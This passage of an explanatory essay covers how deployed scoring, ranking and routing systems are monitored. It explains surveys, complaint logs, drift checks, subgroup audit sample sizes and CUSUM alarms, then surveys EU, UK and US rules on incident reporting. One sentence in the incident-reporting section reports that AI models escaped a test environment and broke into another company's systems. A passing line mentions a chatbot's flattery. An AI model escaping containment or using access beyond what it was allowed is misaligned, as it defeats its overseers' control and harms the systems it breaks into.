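People in a holdout go without the new system's benefits, which is hard to defend when doctors believe a score prevents deaths, though a hospital with too few nurses could draw lots among patients near the cut-off. Holdouts also miss effects that spread. If parties wrote nastier posts because of Facebook's formula, users in the holdout saw those posts too, so the gap between the groups would understate the harm. Navigation has the same problem because all drivers share the roads. This is a reason to compare whole cities on alternate days, as Google did.

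### Asking users and measuring everyone else

A useful survey asks a random sample of users the same specific questions every month. Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 gave the first sign of a problem with its formula. Having representative respondents matters more than having many. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, quotes an expert who warns that people either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. If 200 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, and 40% of those reply but only 10% of the satisfied users do, the survey will receive 80 replies from each group and show half the users as dissatisfied.

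Surveys can also miss a problem that users enjoy. Many people liked GPT-4o's flattery, so they might have said they were happy with it if asked right away. OpenAI could have asked them a week later whether the model's advice had turned out well.

Surveys of users miss the non-users a system affects. To monitor them, the operator first has to list who they might be, then choose something to measure and take a reading before launch. A navigation company could put traffic counters on a random selection of side streets. Google could have added such counters to its ten-city experiment and compared the two kinds of day. Residents of places like Leonia could then have learned how many cars the routing itself had sent, which they didn't know. A hospital could have a nurse phone 100 randomly chosen patients below the cut-off to ask about their health, and would soon reach people in Beth's position.

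The equipment and staff cost money, and the operator gets little in return because the people affected are not its customers. Counters also detect only the harms someone thought to count, and only where they are installed.

### Counting complaints and overturned appeals

Complaints are the easiest data for an operator to get, but they are only useful if someone sorts them. For each complaint, staff record which system and version it concerns and what went wrong. They then track the number of complaints of each type per decision over time. Staff should act on a report of a missing bridge without waiting for a trend. If Google had set a deadline for resolving such reports, the 2020 report from Hickory might have led to a correction.

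Staff remarks belong in the same log. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a specialist in hospital data imagines a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. One nurse notices the problem with one patient, and another had noticed it the year before. Each thinks it was a one-off, and nobody puts the observations together.

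Overturned appeals are harder to interpret. An office might refuse 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. If only five people appeal, all of them wrongly refused, and four win, the office has overturned 0.4% of its refusals and 80% of the appeals have succeeded, but the true error rate is 10%. A sudden rise in successful appeals is still a good reason to start an audit. Patients can't appeal scores they don't know about, such as Impact Pro's, so those scores give no such signal.

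### Why checks on incoming data miss a wrong target

Many monitoring systems look for *drift*, a change in the data reaching the model. The operator saves a picture of the training data, such as the spread of ages and the share of blank fields, and compares each month's data with it. If X stands for the inputs, the check asks whether

P(X this month) = P(X in training).

Such a check works well for finding some malfunctions. At Equifax, a check on the date-based attributes would probably have shown a jump on the day the faulty code went live.

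Comparing new data with the training data would not have helped with Impact Pro, because the gap between cost and illness was already in the training data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sensibly proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. But Impact Pro would also have passed a performance test that used cost as the outcome.

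*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), the best recent evidence for this kind of monitoring, has the same limit. It tracked four clinical models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody altered the models during that time, but all four got worse. One model predicted which inpatients would deteriorate. Its *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly, fell from 1.01 before launch to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The model's ability to rank patients barely changed at first, so a hospital monitoring only the ranking would have noticed the problem late.

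Missing and delayed inputs became more common before or alongside the loss of calibration. Staff could see them immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses for another of the models took two to eight weeks. The study used old records, so it shows that these signals could have given a warning, but not that anyone acted on one.

But Kopanitsa compared each model with its own performance before launch. The deterioration model predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, which depends on free beds and doctors' decisions as well as how ill the patient is. If one group of patients was less likely to get a bed, the model would have learned that from the start, and none of these signals would have changed.

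### How an average hides a small group

Even an operator who measures the right thing can miss a serious fault by looking only at the overall figure. Say that staff audit a random sample of decisions and find 10% of them wrong. Then the error rate doubles to 20% for a group that makes up 5% of cases, and nothing changes for anyone else. The overall rate becomes

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%.

To find out how many audits it takes to detect such a change, write p₁ for the error rate before it and p₂ for the rate after. The formula in Zarathu's *2 sided equality*, an online calculator, gives the number of audited cases needed in each period:

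n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size. For the overall rate, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.094) / 0.005², or about 57,700. Within the group, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.1² = 196. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 201, using a slightly different approximation.

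| What staff compare | Audited cases per period | Time at 1,000 audits a month |
|---|---|---|
| The overall error rate | About 57,700 | Nearly five years |
| The group's rate, auditing only that group | 196 | Six days |
| The group's rate, auditing random cases from everyone | About 3,900 | Four months |

These times assume the operator already has enough audited cases from before the change. The overall figure is so large because the overall change is only a twentieth as big as the change within the group, and the formula divides by the square of the change.

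If the target was wrong from the first day, there is no change to detect, so staff have to compare the group with everyone else in the same period. If the rates are 20% and 10%, they need about 130 cases from the group and 2,470 from the rest, according to the calculator's formula for samples of unequal size. That is 2,600 random audits, or less than three months' work.

### A running total that sounds an alarm

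Testing each month separately wastes information, because several slightly bad months in a row mean more than any one of them. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) alarm adds up the excess. According to JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, the method ignores deviations within a set allowance, k, and signals a change when the total of the rest passes a threshold, h. For an alarm about rising errors, the total in month t is

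Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k),

where xₜ is the number of errors that month and m is the number expected.

With 1,000 random audits a month, about 50 concern the example group, and at a 10% error rate about five of those find an error. Setting m = 5 and k = 1 means subtracting 6 from each month's error count. In this invented series, the group's error rate doubles at the start of month 6.

| Month | Errors in 50 cases | Errors minus 6 | Running total |
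|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 13 |

The alarm sounds in month 8 with h = 8 and in month 9 with h = 10. A common alternative is to sound an alarm only when a single month is more than three standard deviations above normal. Here that would take 12 errors in one month, so the alarm would never have sounded.

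A lower threshold detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines the *average run length* as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The standard figures below are for readings that follow a bell curve, with k set at half a standard deviation and an alarm that responds to both rises and falls.

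| Threshold h | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 168 | 8.4 |
| 5 standard deviations | 465 | 10.4 |

With monthly readings, the lower threshold detects the problem two months sooner but gives a false alarm every 14 years instead of every 39. That seems a good trade-off for one group, but an operator monitoring 20 groups would get a false alarm about every eight months instead of every two years.

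The expected value m deserves more care than the threshold. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* explains that its software uses the average of the data if the user doesn't enter a target value. If a group's error rate had been 20% from the start, the software would treat ten errors a month as normal and the total would show nothing unusual. Setting m from everyone else's error rate avoids this. Updating the baseline later carries a similar risk, because any new baseline can make a long-standing fault count as normal. Such updates are ordinary maintenance. NHS Blood and Transplant, for example, updated the baseline periods for the CUSUMs in its liver work in March 2025, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025).

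### What operators monitor in practice

The best figures on checking and monitoring come from American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses a national survey from 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 71% had checked all or most of them for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% a year earlier. After launch, 58% monitored all or most of their models. Depending on the question, 15% to 21% of respondents did not know the answer, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

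*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but included more hospitals, and reports a lower figure for monitoring after launch, 53%. About a third of hospitals did none of the three checks for most of their models.

Even the higher figures are little evidence of whether hospitals checked for wrong targets, because the hospitals described their own checks and the published results don't show what each check compared. A hospital that had compared Impact Pro's predicted costs with actual costs, by race, could truthfully have reported testing it for both accuracy and bias without checking whether cost was the right thing to predict.

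Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. Hospitals also have more AI to monitor. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. Its output is harder to audit than a risk score because there is often no correct answer to compare it with.

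The interviews are less reassuring than the survey. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on medical AI, and most could describe a model that had failed. In nearly all of these examples, people found the failure by chance or through an improvised check. One interviewee had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. The study was small and its participants all did some academic research, but Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured monitoring, even at large teaching hospitals that build their own models.

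Two research reviews from 2026, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found little direct evidence from live monitoring in routine care. Kopanitsa's results are a good reason to expect monitoring to catch drift, but we don't know how often routine monitoring uncovers a wrong target.

### When alarms mislead or nobody responds

The measure used to check whether a system meets its goal can be as flawed as the target the system was trained on. In the data behind an American heart-failure score, Black patients died in hospital less often than others. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients who were admitted may have been at lower risk because they had better access to heart specialists beforehand. An auditor who checked the score against those deaths would find it accurate, though it might underestimate the risk of Black patients at a hospital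 serving poorer people. Experts at NIST's workshops also raised two other problems: a measure tends to stop working once people are managed by it (*Goodhart's law*), and people tend to look only where data are easy to get. The best defence is probably to use several measures with different weaknesses, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with diagnoses and blood tests, and to keep at least one of them out of the model's training and the staff's performance targets.

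Testing many groups makes false alarms likely. If an analyst runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A stricter level of 0.25% per group lowers that chance to about 5%, but each group then needs about 370 audited cases per period instead of 196. Retesting only the groups that raised an alarm, using new cases, requires fewer audits. It also lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but the chance of detecting a real fault drops from 80% to 64%.

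A real difference may also have little practical effect. Coots and colleagues built a diabetes risk model that left out race, and it clearly misjudged the risks of several groups. Adding race made the model much more accurate but raised the estimated benefit of screening by only 0.2%. The advice stayed the same for 94% of people, and most of the others were so close to the cut-off that a blood test would have done them little good or harm. Before changing a system, an operator should therefore work out how many decisions would change and how much each one matters.

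Audits that compare groups require data on race, health or nationality that people may not want an operator to hold. Rao and colleagues report that even a log without names can identify someone from the times and details of their activity. An operator can reduce this risk by having a separate office hold the sensitive data and share only totals. But that office would normally withhold very small totals to protect people's identities, which would hide problems in the smallest groups, where averages are also most likely to hide them.

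The hardest part of monitoring is responding to an alarm. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what anyone was supposed to do about an anomaly. In the hospital survey, 74% of hospitals said several bodies were accountable for evaluating their models. This can mean thorough checking, but interviews by Owens and colleagues suggest that each body often leaves it to the others. A machine-learning researcher did not think it was a researcher's job to make sure deployment went well, and suspected that hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed to do it. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch errors with sending a whole football team off the field except the goalkeeper.

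The liver scheme's committee had already noticed the cancer fault, so better statistics would have done little to shorten the long delay in correcting it. An operator can decide before launch which result will trigger a review, who may suspend the system, and what will replace it in the meantime.

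## Who is obliged to look, and who is allowed to

Nobody required Optum to compare how ill patients with equal scores were, and no rule required Rotterdam to run the bias test its programmers had written. The European Union's AI Act will require some checks of this kind, but its main duties for most scoring systems start on 2 December 2027. Rules already in force cover large online platforms and American lenders, and British government policy requires public bodies to publish descriptions of their algorithms.

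Under the AI Act, the *provider* is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

| Rule | What it requires or allows | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider monitors the system after sale | Providing a high-risk system | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 |
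| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer monitors the system and tells people it helps decide about them | Using a high-risk system | Starts 2 December 2027 for most scores |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | Learning of one | As for Article 72 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer explains a decision | A request from a person whom the decision seriously affects | As for Article 72 |
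| Digital Services Act, Articles 34–37 | Platform assesses and reduces risks, and pays for an independent audit | Official designation, at 45 million monthly users in the EU | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers get data from platforms | An approved application | In force; internal data since October 2025 |
| UK algorithm record | Public body describes its algorithm | Using one that affects the public | Government policy, not statute |
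| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Lender gives notice; credit bureau investigates disputes | Refusal or worse terms; a dispute | In force |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender gives its reasons | Refusal of credit | In force |

### The AI Act's postponed duties

A system is *high-risk* under the Act if it is a safety component of certain regulated products (Annex I) or has one of the uses listed in Annex III. Examples include analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The list also includes deciding who receives public benefits, so it would probably cover models like Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's. It does not include ranking a social media feed or choosing a driver's route.

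The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and regulated products until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Another reason was a lack of regulators. Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities meant to enforce the Act.

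The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Provider monitoring, incident reports and the right to an explanation come later in the text, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But all three concern high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part. Like the postponed sections, they probably bind nobody until December 2027.

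Many older systems will be exempt even after the duties start. If a private company's system is already in use by then, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. This can discourage vendors from fixing faults. A vendor that replaced the faulty target in an old score would probably be making a significant change and would take on the full set of duties, while a competitor that left the same fault alone would avoid them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows.

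It is unclear whether the monitoring duty would expose a wrong target. Providers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy appropriate to its intended purpose. But the provider specifies that purpose. If it is "predicts next year's costs", comparing predicted with actual costs would seem to be enough, and Impact Pro would have passed. The same comparison looks inadequate if the stated purpose is "finds patients who need extra care". The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. A template that had separate lines for the target and the goal would make a difference between them harder to miss.

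Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for monitoring and report risks to the provider. They must also inform people about the system, which would have helped welfare recipients in Rotterdam, who could not tell whether a model had picked them for investigation. The right to an explanation is narrower and covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A refused benefit qualifies, but a phone call that a nurse never makes may not. An explanation of one decision also can't show that a whole group is faring worse.

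Anyone can complain to the authorities, and public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a provider's documentation through the national regulator. The Act gives researchers and journalists no similar right.

### Would a slow harm count as a "serious incident"?

According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must normally report one within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

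A system with a wrong target isn't malfunctioning, so whether its errors must be reported depends on how broadly regulators read "incident". The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a draft interpretation to comment. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft treats misclassifications and drops in accuracy as incidents. A low score for a sick patient could count as a misclassification, but a score that had predicted the wrong thing equally well from the start would show no drop in accuracy.

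The draft also sets a high bar for breaches of rights (Taylor Wessing, 2025). According to A&O Shearman, such a breach is reportable only if it happens on a large scale, with discriminatory recruitment and credit scoring as examples. So a harm spread over many people can count, provided it amounts to unlawful discrimination. The Commission took comments until 7 November 2025 and may have changed these thresholds since.

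Slow harm to health is harder to fit under the Act, which requires a report once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Suppose a score wrongly leaves 50,000 patients without a nurse, and their chance of an emergency admission that year rises from 10% to 10.4%. The score has caused 200 of their 5,200 admissions, so the chance that it caused any one patient's admission is about 4%. A large enough comparison could establish the link for the group, but a provider reviewing admissions one at a time would find it unlikely in every case.

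The time limit also starts only when the provider knows of the problem. Under such a rule, Optum would apparently have had nothing to report about Impact Pro until the researchers contacted it. A reporting duty might have made hospitals and regulators act sooner after that, but it would not have shortened the six years or more before anyone noticed.

Even sudden and well-publicised failures may fall outside reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argued that the Act made this incident reportable but might not cover future ones.

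### Rules built around events

Organisations usually have criteria for *escalating* an incident, which means passing it up to senior staff or a regulator. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) drew up eight such criteria and tested whether they caught what they were meant to in ten incidents involving hacking, weapons of mass destruction, psychological harm and groups of AI systems. It found that the criteria relied on three layers: definitions, available data, and the rule that triggers escalation. A gap in one layer carries through to the next. If the benefits office whose model misfiles appeals does not define a misfiled letter as an incident, nobody logs it, and a rule to escalate after 50 cases in a month is never triggered.

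The researchers identified several design patterns that lead to under-detection in current frameworks, including the AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. One is assessing incidents individually, which misses harm that accumulates. Another is applying rules meant for single events to a persistent condition. For example, a system with the wrong target has had it since the day it started, so there is no later date on which the problem occurred.

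They propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, an idea from financial services. The operator decides in advance how much of a harm is tolerable and keeps measuring it. For example, a city might let the share of people its model wrongly flags differ between groups by at most two percentage points. The first version of Amsterdam's Smart Check wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. Monitoring could have detected that this gap exceeded the limit without anyone having to identify a victim. Ten incidents are a small test, though, and none of the four areas is scoring or ranking. This kind of monitoring also misses any harm that no one chose to measure.

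In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) derived seven design choices from earlier literature, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters stay anonymous. They then compared reporting systems in nine American industries, from aviation and nuclear power to pesticides. Eight of the nine had more than the kind of independent database that AI researchers mostly rely on.

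One recommendation is to collect reports from many kinds of people, because each sees different things. In one emergency department, health workers' reports identified the most new incidents, but reports from patients, families and risk managers added others. In American aviation, a study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that had already come from other sources.

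For background systems, this is a reason to take reports from nurses, caseworkers and residents as well as from providers. Those reports would not be enough to catch failures that nobody has seen. Wei and Heim's distinction between incidents and *hazards*, conditions in a system that could lead to harm, is more useful here. The patient group warned about the liver score in 2015, three years before the score was used to rank anyone. There was no incident to report yet, but a channel that accepted hazards could have recorded the warning.

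### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

Every year, designated platforms must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, elections, public health and people's well-being, among other things, and consider how their ranking systems contribute. They must also do this before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Facebook would have had to write such an assessment before its 2018 ranking change if the rules had applied then. It might still not have predicted the angry posts, because the company does the assessing and chooses much of what to measure. The 2026 amendment also makes these assessments and audits the starting point for examinations under the AI Act of AI systems built into large platforms.

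Google Maps has been a designated platform since 2023. The list of risks doesn't include traffic, although a regulator could perhaps treat crashes and noise on a side street as public health risks.

Article 40 gives outsiders the strongest right of access in any of these laws. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the result and can protect the data. The platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides. This route to internal data opened on 29 October 2025, so a study that followed users for a year could barely have finished by December 2026.

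Access to public data, such as posts and share counts, began earlier. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. The experiments on Twitter's and X's feeds did not depend on this law, because the researchers worked through volunteers' browsers. Browsers show what people saw, but not the weights in the formula or the results of a company's own holdouts, both of which vetted access could in principle reveal.

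### What a reader learns from the UK record

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, published in June 2025, describes seven transplant schemes in a single record, including the one that uses the liver score. It identifies who writes the rules, who programs them and who monitors them. Staff review a new scheme every three months at first, report on it every six months, and review it fully after five years. Patients can question their position through their doctors, a charity or NHS Blood and Transplant, which promises a reasoned reply.

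The record also lists six risks. One is that IT systems fail to reflect the latest clinical requirements, which is close to what happened during the 17 months when the cancer correction had been approved but not put into use. Another is that the algorithms have "significant adverse effects for some patients". The listed safeguard is that patients and doctors take part in design and review, but a patient group took part in 2015 and its objection did not change the five-year limit.

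Readers cannot tell from the record who these patients might be. Under "model performance" it has links to research papers but no results. It omits the five-year limit and the cancer fault, and lists the liver model's version as March 2018, although a correction took effect in October 2022. A persistent reader could follow a link to the liver policy and work out how the score is calculated, but would still not learn how long younger patients wait. The transplant registry holds patients' ages, waiting times and outcomes, so NHS Blood and Transplant could add a small table of results by age without collecting new data.

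### Notice and disputes in American credit law

When an American lender refuses credit because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell the applicant which bureau supplied the report, what score the lender used and which main factors lowered the score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, which the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately entitles refused applicants to the lender's specific reasons for refusing.

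These rights give people a letter telling them that a score exists and has counted against them, which Impact Pro's patients lacked. But the rights apply only when someone has applied for something and been refused. A hospital that doesn't phone a patient hasn't refused a request, so it would not normally owe the patient any notice. The right to dispute also covers only facts in the file, such as whether a payment was missed, so it was little help against Equifax's faulty calculation. Nor would it help an applicant challenge a formula that predicts the wrong thing.

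### The case against wider duties

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the delay postponed this problem without fixing it. EU lawmakers partly agreed. Their amendment describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected, but attributes this to late standards and missing authorities rather than to the cost of the checks themselves. Amsterdam's whole project, including its bias tests and live pilot, cost less than a quarter of one year's projected savings. A small firm with three customers can't spread the cost as a city can, and the amendment simplifies some duties for such firms. Civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement instead of further relief, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

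Over-reporting is a more serious objection for slow harms, because finding them requires statistical tests, which produce false alarms. If 1,000 deployers each tested ten groups a month at the 5% level and reported every significant difference, regulators would receive about 500 reports a month even if every system were fair. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but hide small, lasting harms again. It would probably work better for operators to publish the same few figures every year, whether or not they look alarming, and to keep urgent reports for sudden failures. Wei and Heim add that people report less freely to an agency that can fine them, so a channel for learning may have to be separate from one for penalties.

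Companies also object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the credit-check company had used her data. If the company believed this would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see. The objection is weaker still for an outcome audit, because an auditor needs the scores and records of what happened to people afterwards, but not the formula.

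Privacy is harder to answer, because finding a difference between ethnic groups usually requires knowing people's ethnicity. The 2026 amendment lets providers and deployers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. It does not oblige them to look, beyond the existing duties on providers of high-risk systems. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, which could make the comparison hard to repeat years later. They also may not pass the data to anyone else, so an operator can use this permission to audit itself but not to let a university check the result.
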